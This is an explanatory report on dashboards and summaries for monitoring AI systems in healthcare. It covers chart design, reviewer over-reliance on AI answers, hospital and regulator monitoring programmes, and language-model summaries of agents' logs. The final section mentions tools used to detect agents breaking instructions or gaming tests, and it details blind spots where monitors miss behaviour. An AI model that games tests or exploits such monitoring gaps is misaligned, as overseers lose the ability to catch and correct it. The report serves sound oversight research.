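Psychologists have generally found that more people answer such questions correctly when given counts than when given percentages, though many still get them wrong. Icon arrays can help people who are weak with numbers, if they can read simple graphs. Counts should also share a denominator, because "1 in 50" contains a larger number than "1 in 20" but describes a smaller risk.

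More sophisticated charts may suit numerate readers better. Schmidtke and colleagues describe a study by Hildon, Allwood and Black in which people found funnel charts harder to understand than other displays, such as bar charts, and mostly didn't prefer them. After the researchers explained the charts, the more numerate people liked them more. A committee that includes patients should therefore get an explanation with the chart, and preferably a sentence stating the main result.

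A bar chart can exaggerate a change if its vertical axis doesn't start at zero. If an override rate rises from 8% to 10%, the second bar is 25% taller than the first when the axis starts at zero, but three times as tall when it starts at 7%. Readers tend to judge differences by the lengths they see, so bars should start at zero. A line chart may need a narrower range to show any movement, and control limits then help readers judge whether the movement is large.

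### Confidence intervals and the spread of individuals

Bars that don't show uncertainty can lead to other mistakes. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (Holder and Xiong, 2022) cites research in which one in five people thought the tip of a bar marked the outer limit of the data rather than the average. It also cites experiments in which people understood the data better from displays that showed its shape than from bars, even bars with error bars. Animated displays that show one possible outcome after another worked better still.

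Error bars are ambiguous because they can show two quite different things. A confidence interval shows how precisely the analyst has estimated an average, and it shrinks as the number of cases grows. A prediction interval shows where most individual cases fall, and more data doesn't make it much narrower. Suppose an advocate compares how long patients wait after the prescription system escalates their requests, with 400 patients in each group:

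| | Average wait | 95% confidence interval | Range covering about 95% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a disability | 64 hours | 63–65 hours | 40–88 hours |
| Other patients | 60 hours | 59–61 hours | 36–84 hours |

The confidence intervals are far apart, so the difference in averages is unlikely to be due to chance. But the individual waits overlap almost completely. If the waits follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient with a disability will have waited longer than a randomly chosen patient without one only about 59% of the time. A reader who mistakes the confidence intervals for the range of individual waits would conclude that nearly every patient with a disability waits longer than everyone else.

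### Group averages and stereotypes

That mistake can affect how readers see the people in a group. Holder and Xiong ran four online experiments in the United States using charts of invented groups that differed in outcomes such as pay, literacy or life expectancy. The charts gave no reasons for the differences. Participants rated possible explanations from 0 to 100. Some explanations credited or blamed the groups' members, for example by saying that one group worked harder. Others pointed to circumstances, such as one group working in more expensive restaurants.

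| Participants | Display that hid more of the spread | Display that showed more of it | Extra agreement with personal explanations when the spread was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 329 | Bars | A dot for each person | 7.1 points |
| 434 | Averages only | Prediction intervals | 7.3 points |
| 434 | Averages only | A dot for each person | 5.1 points (not significant) |
| 281 | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | 5.1 points |

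The second and third rows come from the same experiment. A fourth experiment, with 266 people, found no difference between charts with equal and unequal numbers of dots per group.

These effects are small, about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, but all are in the same direction. The third experiment is the weakest because it didn't establish that the display affected personal explanations more than others. In all four experiments, people agreed more with explanations based on circumstances than with personal ones, and the displays made no significant difference to their agreement with the circumstantial explanations. Still, in the first experiment, an average of 38% of participants endorsed personal explanations that nothing in the chart supported.

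Colours seem to matter less than the spread. *Color, Gender, and Bias* (2025) tested stereotyped colours in charts that people used to make pay decisions and found no definitive evidence that colour alone triggered stereotyping.

A dashboard for patient advocates should show the spread within each group alongside the averages. If it shows only that patients who need an interpreter have more escalations, readers may decide that these patients give poor answers, when the cause could be a bad translation. Listing the recorded reason for each escalation would give the committee some evidence of the cause, though Holder and Xiong did not test this.

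Showing the spread as two overlapping clouds of dots could also make the four-hour difference in waiting times look unimportant, which would be a drawback for an advocate who wants the committee to act on it. Holder and Xiong measured how people explained differences but did not measure whether they wanted to reduce them. Marking both averages clearly on top of the individual waits would keep the difference visible.

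Many outcomes in a decision log are also yes-or-no results, which have no spread of this kind. If the system escalates 20% of requests from one group and 13% from another, two icon arrays of 100 figures would show that most requests from both groups were not escalated.

### When reviewers see the AI's answer

A well-designed chart can still display poor data if reviewers' responses are unreliable. Two recent experiments measured how people perform when they see an AI's answer, looking separately at when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

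In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same 1,918 sentences and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. A company could let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the others to people.

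The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences, averaging about 72 participants per version. Some saw only web searches and quoted evidence that the AI had collected. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

| Help shown | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
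| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% correct | Significantly worse than with no help |

People who saw the AI's full case did best when the AI was right but did worse than people without help when it was wrong, so they gained no significant benefit overall. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, and it raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The true gain may be different, because the two baseline figures in the table imply an overall baseline accuracy of about 67%, not 69.3%.

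The problem occurred despite warnings on the display that the AI's verdict could be wrong and that its summary could be misleading. Showing people an argument for each verdict avoided the harm but didn't help them, possibly because they ignored both arguments.

The benefit of evidence also faded with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool had become much better at the task, and without help they answered correctly on 82.7% of all sentences. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full display, which included confidence, reduced it. A hospital that tests a display on new reviewers should therefore test it again after several months.

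Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on a wider range of questions, from science problems to detecting deception. On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, people answered 28.4% correctly alone and 38.3% after seeing the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. The AI alone scored 37.7%. Seeing the answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

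Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. People did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong, so the figures show a lack of protection rather than harm. However, the paper's examples suggest that some people did rely on the AI too much. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, and on tedious tasks some used a suggestion to avoid checking for themselves.

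Xu and colleagues also split questions into smaller parts and asked people to answer the parts the AI was unsure about. Their accuracy then depended less on whether the AI was right, but the effect varied by task. The method raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, made no difference to detecting deception and lowered accuracy by about 42 points on hard science questions. In the deception tasks, the AI's smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none were about whether the other party was behaving suspiciously. The paper is inconsistent about whether participants saw the AI's proposed answers to the parts, so it is hard to know why the method reduced over-reliance.

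Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make their own decision first. Those results support having physicians record a decision on some renewals before they see the system's answer.

These results matter for anyone who reads an override rate, because the rate depends on the reviewers' screen as well as on the system's errors. Suppose the prescription system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the company adds the AI's reasoning to the physicians' screen:

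| | Evidence only | Evidence and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| System errors caught | 60 | 40 |
| Right decisions reversed | 90 | 36 |
| Override rate | 15% | 7.6% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 130 | 96 |

In this invented example, the override rate halves and the total number of wrong decisions falls, but the physicians now let through 60 of the system's errors instead of 40. If those errors endanger patients and a needless reversal only delays a refill, the new screen is worse. The log should therefore record which version of the screen each reviewer saw.

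### How far the results carry over

The participants in these experiments were students, hospital decision-makers and people recruited online. None of the experiments tested regulators or patient advocates as a group, and none used the decision log of an AI system in operation. Jain and colleagues came closest with their sentences from Gemini, but their reviewers had no patients to protect and no other work waiting. Physicians know more about prescriptions than paid volunteers know about random facts, which should help physicians catch errors. But they also see the same system every day, so they may come to trust it more.

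Limits would probably help overseers spot unusual points too, because a chart of weekly override rates looks much like a chart of waiting times. It is harder to predict whether they would lead to better decisions. The students and the hospital staff answered differently even with the same charts, and a regulator who can withdraw a licence faces different consequences from a manager who can order an investigation.

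Few researchers check such results with new participants. *Replication Studies* (2026) examined 86 replications in research on data displays and found that a small set of studies on how people perceive graphs was replicated repeatedly, while most of the original studies were followed up in only one paper. The replications often used different kinds of participants, so it is hard to tell whether a different result is due to the display or the people.

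A regulator could test its own dashboard fairly cheaply. Researchers would take a real log, plant a known fault in it, randomly assign overseers to one of two displays and ask them what they would do. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct decisions from 40% to 60%, the researchers would need about 100 people per display, roughly as many as Anell and colleagues recruited.

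## Dashboards that hospitals built and what their users asked for

Several hospitals have built dashboards for AI systems that affect their patients, whereas most of the chart experiments used invented data. The hospitals' accounts describe what each panel contains, who helped design it and, in one case, the faults it exposed.

### From risk score to clinic visit

*Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (2024) describes an AI model that a large academic medical centre in the Midwestern United States introduced in 2021 to prevent falls among older adults. The model scores those who visit the emergency department on their risk of returning within six months because of a fall. If the score exceeds a threshold, the physician sees an alert at discharge and can order or reject a referral to a falls clinic with one click. The clinic can take only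 about five of these referrals a week, so managers adjust the threshold to keep referrals near that number.

A referral does no good unless the patient reaches the clinic. The project team therefore counted how many patients were eligible, flagged, referred, scheduled and seen, and drew the counts as an alluvial chart. In this kind of chart, bands run from left to right and split at each step, and the width of each band shows how many patients it contains. An invented month might look like this:

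| Step | Patients who continue | Patients who leave at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | 1,000 | |
| Flagged | 50 | 950 below the threshold |
| Referred | 22 | 28 whose physician rejected the referral |
| Appointment made | 13 | 4 not interested, 2 in hospice care, 2 already patients of the clinic, 1 treated elsewhere |
| Seen at the clinic | 9 | 4 who did not attend |

The override rate here is 28/50, or 56%. It reveals nothing about the 13 patients whom physicians referred but the clinic never saw.

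The alluvial chart gives the overview, and control charts show single steps in detail, such as the referral rate. The team could use the control charts to check, for example, whether a presentation about the system at a staff meeting had changed anything. Other panels show the distribution of risk scores, how many patients were referred more than once and how many referrals staff had to classify by hand.

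The dashboard exposed several faults. Physicians were referring people in end-of-life hospice care and people who already attended the clinic, so the team excluded both groups from the alerts. An accuracy figure might not have revealed the hospice problem, because a hospice patient can be at high risk of falling and still have no use for the referral. More patients than expected also said they weren't interested, so the team rewrote the explanation in patients' discharge papers. Early comments suggest that the new wording helped, but the change was too recent to evaluate.

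While building the dashboard, the team also found that schedulers recorded their reasons for cancelling referrals in different places. Some used the intended field, most typed the reason in a comment, and some put it in a separate note that the team hadn't known to check. Software that read only the intended field would have missed most of the reasons.

The dashboard has no panel for the model's accuracy, because the team would have to wait six months to learn who fell. The adjustable threshold could also hide a data error. If an error lowered many patients' scores, managers would see fewer referrals and lower the threshold to get back to five a week, while some high-risk patients still went unflagged. Marking every threshold change on the charts would help overseers notice such an error.

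Five referrals a week is also too few for a control chart to have a lower limit, so managers would have to look for a run of low weeks instead.

The reviewers of the dashboard drafts were a physician, research specialists and systems engineers who all worked on the project. They knew the system well enough to ask why it flagged so many patients already in treatment. A patient representative might need a note beside the chart to see that flagging these patients was a problem.

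### Many models on one screen

A hospital may run dozens of models, and few committees have time to study an alluvial chart for each. Vanderbilt University Medical Center built its Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS) to monitor models across the organisation. Embi (2024), who leads the work, defines algorithmovigilance as the methods for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. The word is modelled on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for harmful effects.

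*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a design process with three stages. Clinicians, hospital leaders and technical experts developed early prototypes in nine joint sessions. The team then interviewed eight people about a working version and revised it. Finally, specialists from several fields carried out a heuristic evaluation, checking the interface against established rules of good design.

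Users needed different amounts of detail, so the system has a dashboard of performance measures, short expandable summaries, and a page for each model. A hospital leader can scan the summaries and open a model's page only if something has changed. Users also needed help working together, since the people who notice a fault, those who understand its clinical meaning, and those who repair the software often work in different departments.

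Embi explains in Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* that staff can set acceptable bounds for each measure, including accuracy, precision, drift, fairness and how clinicians respond to alerts. If a measure goes out of bounds, staff can investigate, correct the model, notify the teams that use it or pause it.

Setting limits on many measures produces many false alarms. A hospital with 20 models and six measures for each has 120 charts. If each chart gets one point a week, chance alone would put about 17 points a year outside limits set at three standard deviations, and about 280 outside limits set at two. A summary that also shows how large a change is and how long it has lasted would help a committee decide which alarms to pursue.

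Hospitals that use one language model for many tasks could need fewer charts if they monitored abilities that the tasks share, such as summarising a record. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes this approach but says researchers still have to find out which displays would suit it.

Embi calls the current VAMOS a "1.0 version". Vanderbilt has licensed it to an open-source collaborative whose listed members include UCSF, OHSU and Mass General Brigham. Embi says a hospital with more Hispanic patients, for example, might notice a fault in a shared model first and warn the others. For this to work, the hospitals have to compute each measure the same way, and the collaborative is developing common definitions with HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data. The Vanderbilt group also runs randomised trials, including one of AI advice on preventing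 blood clots, but that trial tests the advice rather than the dashboard.

### A named owner and an agreed action

Setting a bound achieves little if nobody has to respond when a model crosses it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care tries to prevent this. Staff write a monitoring plan for each system that states when to review each measure, who must act and what they should do. The measures cover system integrity (whether the software runs without errors, including after changes to other hospital software), performance (whether its outputs remain accurate as medical practice changes) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients).

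A plan for the invented prescription system might contain these entries:

| | Measure | Review | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Requests for which the pharmacy record fails to load | Daily | IT manager | Above 2%: send all requests to physicians until the fault is repaired |
| Performance | Wrong approvals in a random sample, judged by a physician who cannot see the system's answer | Monthly | Lead physician | Above 4%: stop automatic approvals for the affected drugs |
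| Impact | Patients who run out of a drug while waiting for a renewal | Every three months | Hospital committee | No fewer than before the system: consider retiring it |

Someone without statistical training can use such a table because the difficult decisions come first. The committee agrees on the 4% limit before it knows the result, so a department that likes the system can't easily argue for a more generous one afterwards.

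Stanford also has a tool that identifies inpatients who might benefit from hospice care. Clinicians can answer its suggestions with responses such as "Reach out to team" or "Not relevant", according to *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a blog post by Censinet, which sells risk-management software. If too many responses are "Not relevant", staff adjust the tool or retire it.

This rule needs a minimum number of responses. Suppose the limit is 50% and clinicians find 40% of suggestions irrelevant in the long run. The tool would exceed the limit by chance about 13% of the time with 20 responses, but less than 2% of the time with 100. The rule also covers only patients the tool suggested, so it can't measure how many suitable patients the tool missed.

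Many hospitals haven't got this far, and most institutions interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* were monitoring their models by improvised methods. One medical informatics chief recalled that nobody at their institution had monitored anything about five years earlier, and that its first rule was to check each model at least once a year. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), some organisations now share responsibility for each model among a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional. The monitoring plan should still say which of the three can pause the model. IHI adds that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Keyes and colleagues also list cost as an obstacle, as well as departments defining success differently.

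### Warnings before the right answer is known

Stanford researchers propose a warning signal for software that looks for brain bleeds on scans. The signal requires neither outcomes nor expert judgments. Their Ensemble Monitoring Model, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), sends each scan to five additional models and counts how many agree with the main software. Low agreement signals that the radiologist should take extra care. The method doesn't require access to the main software's internal workings, which companies rarely provide.

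Suppose the main software misreads 50 of 1,000 scans. The five models mostly disagree with it on 35 of those scans and on 95 of the 950 that it read correctly. The radiologist gets 130 warnings, 27% of which point to a real error. The software misread only 15 of the other 870 scans (1.7%), but these errors are the most dangerous because the models made the same mistake and the radiologist got no warning. According to the brief, physicians are more likely to use an output that comes with clear confidence information. As in the fact-checking experiments, that could do harm when the AI is wrong.

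An overseer could plot the weekly share of scans with low agreement. A rise would be a reason to investigate, though the hospital might simply be receiving more difficult scans.

Two British hospital groups have tried a dashboard that also works without a reference standard. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) imitated live use by running two commercial AI products on old chest X-rays, 898 at the first site and 564 at the second. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes FAMOS. The dashboard's three panels cover the quality of the X-rays, the AI's findings, and how often human readers accept its output. On average, a result appeared on the dashboard 20 seconds after the X-ray arrived.

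The first panel flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient, but their breakdown covers only 66, or 85%. The total of 78 means little, because they set the cut-off slightly above the level that 90% of the same X-rays fell below, so the panel would flag nearly one in ten even if every image were excellent.

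The second panel used cumulative sum charts to check whether each finding had become more or less common than expected for patients of the same age and sex. It raised alarms for four findings. Each finding had two charts, one for increases and one for decreases, and each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two products reported 40 findings between them, chance alone would produce about four alarms. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alarms may be due to chance.

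For the third panel, four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's output for 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. At the first site, agreement started at about 72% and didn't rise. At the second, the fitted rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The abstract suggests growing automation bias, but the paper acknowledges that the readers may have learned when to trust the AI. No individual reader's chart crossed its limits. The readers at the second site were also more junior and did the reviews alongside their ordinary duties and on-call work, while most readers at the first site were experienced and had time set aside.

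More detailed feedback might help explain such a rise. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform for running imaging AI inside a hospital. Clinicians who use it can record whether they agree with the AI, the correct label, the reason for any uncertainty, poor image quality and what they did next. The corrected labels give overseers specific errors to examine, but clinicians still provide them after seeing the AI's answer.

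The British trial also had missing data. FAMOS kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's too late, so they could analyse the first two panels for only one site. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic archiving.

### What users found difficult

Other researchers have studied how people use oversight displays, mostly in small groups. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in Germany with experts in psychology and computer science, in groups of three. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 41 student answers to each of two exercises, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating.

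Participants preferred approaches that used their judgment, such as focusing on borderline grades or on mistakes the AI was likely to make. In discussions afterwards, they asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with colleagues and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these requests with a theory of good working conditions to produce twelve design considerations, but did not test whether an interface built this way would help people find more errors. A hospital that lets reviewers choose interesting cases should also keep a random sample.

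*A Graphical Toolkit for Longitudinal Dataset Maintenance and Predictive Model Training* tested prototype screens for managing hospital models. Users completed 71% of the tasks without help. The prototype scored 75.8 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ease-of-use questionnaire. The average for business software prototypes is 67.6.

Only six people took part (two specialists in health data, two chief information officers and two health researchers), and the average score comes from four of them. Using the dashboard charts without guidance was among their hardest tasks, so a lay committee would probably need more help. They also asked for more sophisticated displays of performance than a summary score plotted over time. People can find a misleading chart very easy to use, so a high usability score doesn't mean that they interpret the chart correctly.

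The 15 experienced physicians and nurses interviewed for *Be Really Careful about That* looked at displays of early warning scores, which estimate a hospital patient's risk of deteriorating. They wanted to see which way a score was moving, because a high score that is falling may need less attention than a lower one that is rising. They also wanted to know how old the data were, and one suggested greying out laboratory results more than 24 hours old.

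Whether a reading is worrying can also depend on the patient's other results. One clinician explained that a normal heart rate of 84 would be worrying in a patient whose haemoglobin had dropped from nine to six overnight, because the heart should beat faster after heavy blood loss. Another warned that a new colour scheme could clash with the colours clinicians already rely on in the patient record. Percentiles confused some participants, and "comet graphs", which used shape and colour to show the range and age of measurements, were unpopular.

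Some clinicians misunderstood how the predictions worked. One asked, "How does it know what I did?" Another wondered whether a score would reflect fluids given 15 minutes earlier. A dashboard could help with the second question by showing when the score was last calculated and which data it used.

These clinicians were thinking about individual patients, so their requests suit reviewers better than overseers. A committee, for example, would need to know how often the system acted on old data rather than the age of one blood test. One participant suspected that most colleagues' opinions about displays had little evidence behind them and wanted designers to rely on studies instead. Designers can still use preferences to find where people get confused, but not to establish which display leads to better care.

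### What patients want to question and correct

None of these design studies included patients among the users. *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* (Eisner, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 58 people in six areas of the United Kingdom about a system that would use phone questionnaires and sensor data to predict relapses. The system was still in development, so participants responded to a description of it.

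They wanted to know in advance how often the system would raise false alarms and miss relapses. Many said that missed relapses would waste the chance to get help early. False alarms worried people most if clinicians might act on them without asking. Some feared that being told they were relapsing could make them ill, and others feared a forced hospital stay or more medication. People who trusted their clinicians generally worried less, because they expected a phone call in which they could explain that they were well.

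One participant said they would use the system only if wrong information did not stay on their record. This could conflict with an auditor's need to see false alarms in order to count them. A hospital could keep the original alert in the system's decision log, marked as wrong, and remove it from the health record that clinicians read. The log would need fields for the patient's objection, who considered it and what they decided.

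A patient's objection doesn't settle whether an alert was wrong. One participant recognised that the computer might be right and that they might have to "face facts" about getting ill. So someone who knows the case has to judge the disagreement. A dashboard could show how many patients disputed an alert, how often staff upheld the objection and how long it took. A low number of disputes might mean only that patients didn't know they could object.

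Participants also suggested a dedicated team to check alerts, because ordinary clinicians might not know how to interpret the data. One called it an "oversight committee" and also wanted outside supervision if a private company ran the system. People with experience of psychosis could serve on such a committee. The study had a panel of 12 people with personal or family experience, and four people with lived experience of psychosis helped analyse the interviews.

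The results may not apply to patients renewing a blood-pressure prescription, because few of them fear that a wrong decision will put them in hospital against their will. But they too might want to know the error rates, have a wrong entry corrected and talk to a person who can change the decision.

### Regulators as users

The United Kingdom has the clearest example of a regulator testing monitoring tools with the people who make and use them. In 2024, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched a programme in which companies test AI medical devices under its supervision. By 2026, 11 innovators had taken part, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* includes FAMOS as a case study from the first phase.

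The agency also held workshops on monitoring devices after sale. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* lists participants from industry, clinical practice, regulation, academia and technology, but doesn't mention patient groups. The workshops let regulators discuss what they need from a dashboard, though using one to find a failing product is much harder.

In the second phase, the programme examined how monitoring could work with device changes that the company and the regulator agree on in advance. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* reports tests with written scenarios in which monitoring data triggered such a change and then helped to check the updated product. This could shorten the time between a warning and a repair, but the scenarios can't show how often real monitoring data would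 trigger the right change.

There is demand for better monitoring. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) concludes from the second phase that a product may not perform in real use as it did in controlled tests. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a separate call for evidence did not consider the current rules sufficient. The 761 responses came from people and organisations that chose to reply, so they may not represent clinicians or the public. On 6 October 2026, the MHRA announced a third phase that will focus on monitoring products after sale.

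The American College of Radiology runs a US registry called Assess-AI. It collects results from AI tools at participating sites and compares them with radiologists' reports, so that a site can see whether its figures differ from those elsewhere. A registry can reveal a fault that is too rare for one hospital to notice. But the reports are not an independent reference standard if the radiologists saw the AI's output first.

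Patient advocates may not be able to use a regulator's data even when the data are public. The US Food and Drug Administration has a public dashboard of suspected drug side effects, but nonspecialists have trouble navigating and interpreting it, according to *Design Principles for Interactive Dashboards in Drug Safety Surveillance*. The dashboard emphasises the number of reports. A public dashboard for prescription software should also give the number of renewals as a denominator.

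Patients have had some influence at an earlier stage. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* describes one health system's rules for evaluating and monitoring AI, which drew on interviews that included patients. A patient who helps write the rules can make sure that they cover waiting times or language barriers. To find out whether patients understand the finished dashboard, designers would still have to watch them use it.

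### Whether dashboards lead to better decisions

No published study appears to show that a dashboard led overseers to change or stop an AI system earlier or more wisely than they would have without it. The falls dashboard comes closest because its users changed the alerts after seeing where patients dropped out. But the team already met every week, so it might have found the hospice referrals without the dashboard, and there was no comparison group to test this. Vanderbilt and Stanford have described how staff can pause or retire a model, but those descriptions don't show that staff do so sooner. Luis and colleagues did not evaluate corrective actions.

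Evidence is lacking partly because a single hospital has few failures to study. Suppose a hospital runs 20 models and two fail badly enough each year to need a change. A randomised trial would need about 65 failures for an 80% chance of showing that a dashboard halves the average time taken to make that change. Collecting that many in a year would require about 33 hospitals, or more if failures at the same hospital tend to be similar. A network like the VAMOS collaborative could eventually be large enough.

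Replaying old logs would be quicker. Researchers could take logs from systems that hospitals later corrected or withdrew and show them to committees one week at a time, with or without the dashboard. They would record the week each committee asked for a change and the change it chose. Some logs should come from systems that worked well, because otherwise a dashboard that led committees to stop every system would get a perfect score.

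## Tests of summaries made from language-model agents' written logs

The log entries of a falls model or a prescription model are short enough to replay to a committee. A language-model agent's log is much longer because the agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a pharmacy database. The log is mostly text: the messages the agent exchanged with people, its tool calls and their results, and the reasoning it wrote along the way.

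In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe an agent assigned to research and write a paper on machine learning. It made 554 tool calls and delegated work to sub-agents 79 times. The agent and its sub-agents together produced almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very roughly 10 million words, or four months of full-time reading.

Companies and researchers use other language models to read and condense agents' logs. When an overseer sees "side effects reported: 3.1%" on a dashboard built from these summaries, the figure is based on one model's interpretations of another model's text.

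### From transcript to chart

Suppose the prescription system is now an agent that chats with patients and looks up their records. One conversation might pass through these steps:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Split | Software cuts the record into 40 numbered events: messages, tool calls and passages of reasoning |
| Label | A model reads event 17, "been a bit wobbly on the stairs", and labels it a possible side effect |
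| Group | Software puts the conversation with 30 others about dizziness |
| Count | The dashboard shows 31 of 1,000 conversations, or 3.1% |
| Summarise | A model writes: "Some patients reported dizziness, and the agent escalated most of them" |
| Link | Each statement opens a list of conversations, and each conversation opens at the relevant event |

If the labelling model misses the remark about the stairs, no later step will recover it.

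Some counts need no interpretation. Transect, a free tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates scanners that extract recorded facts, such as when a person sent a message, from scanners that ask a model for a judgment. A dashboard should mark the same difference, because "the agent opened the laboratory record in 600 conversations" is a much more reliable claim than "the agent was careful in 600 conversations".

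Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its Claude models (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions with similar numbers. A model names each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. For private conversations, only authorised staff can open the examples behind a group, so most viewers cannot carry out the last step in the table.

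Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, is designed for agents' logs. Researchers write a question, and a model answers it for every transcript. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) applied it to 2,184 transcripts, with GPT-5 as the judge, to look for behaviour such as breaking instructions or gaming a test. The researchers started with simple questions and refined them, usually into full decision trees. This makes the answers more consistent, but a question refined on one set of transcripts also needs testing on a fresh set.

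### What summaries can reveal

The best argument for these tools is that they can reveal problems that no single record shows. Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed the accounts. In medicine, a summary might group reports from 20 clinics that had each seen one patient with the same odd complaint after a software update.

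Summaries are also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that summarizing 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each costs $48.81. A person would need about 5,000 hours to read them, and many patients would object to a stranger reading theirs.

A summary of a single long run can show where the agent's effort went. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, writing the paper and reviewing the draft used about three quarters of the tokens, while devising a solution to the research problem used well under 1%. Readers could not have learned this from the finished paper. The figures don't show why the split was so uneven. The agent may have preferred writing, the setup may have given it little help with the science, or some of its ideas may have been labelled as other kinds of work.

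### How accurate the labels are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance. It recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did about as well across languages. This is good evidence that Clio can identify the broad topics people discuss, but weaker evidence for safety monitoring, because the test scored broad categories. A conversation about chest pain placed under "health questions" would count as correct even if its description left out the pain. Real conversations also change subject more than artificial ones built around a topic.

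Pilditch and colleagues measured how consistently a model labelled the main agent's 580 outputs. It labelled each output five times, and all five labels matched for about 82% of them. As they point out, a model can be consistently wrong. For example, it might misread "wobbly on the stairs" as a remark about the patient's house all five times. Claude Opus 4.7 both did the work and labelled it, so it might have overlooked the same things in both roles. Only a comparison with independent human labels could show how many labels were right.

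Some passages can't be labeled. Pilditch and colleagues also traced 922 cases in which one part of the system read a file written by another. They could assign a purpose to 364 and left the other 558 (61%) as unclear. A dashboard pie chart that omitted the unclear cases would look complete but cover only 39% of the file reads.

A missing label is also weak evidence that a behaviour didn't occur. Only 2 of the 580 outputs carried the label for forming hypotheses, but each output could have only one label, so outputs that included hypotheses in passing may have received other labels. Tamkin and colleagues likewise warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. A dashboard that reports "No cases found" should therefore also show how many known cases the tool found in testing.

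*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) offers a sound way to test the labels that do appear. In the study, an AI agent searched a collection of Slovak web pages for faulty documents, such as pages in the wrong language. A native speaker then judged 358 documents, including 40 random controls, without knowing whether each had been selected by the agent, by simpler methods or at random. A hospital could similarly have a physician judge conversations without knowing which had been flagged. The test shows how often a flagged item is faulty, but not how many faulty items the agent missed.

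### Omissions, overgeneralisation and invented content

The written summary can mislead even when the labels are correct. In the example, "the agent escalated most of them" is true whether the agent escalated 16 of the 31 dizzy patients or 30. If it escalated 16, the other 15 may have had their blood-pressure drug renewed without a physician's involvement. The summary should give the count and link to the 15 cases that were not escalated.

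Broad group names can also hide important subtopics. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's weaknesses, along with descriptions that miss sarcasm or contain invented details. They recommend using the results as leads for further investigation, not as grounds for a decision.

Privacy rules can remove the rare cases that matter most. Clio ordinarily discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. If 12 patients on blood thinners reported bleeding, their reports would either be discarded or end up in a larger group about side effects. Anthropic switches this filter off for safety investigations and restricts who can see the results. A hospital could do the same for a small safety team. Lowering the minimum for everyone would be risky, because *CLIOPATRA* argues that someone could extract private information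 from Clio's summaries despite their protections.

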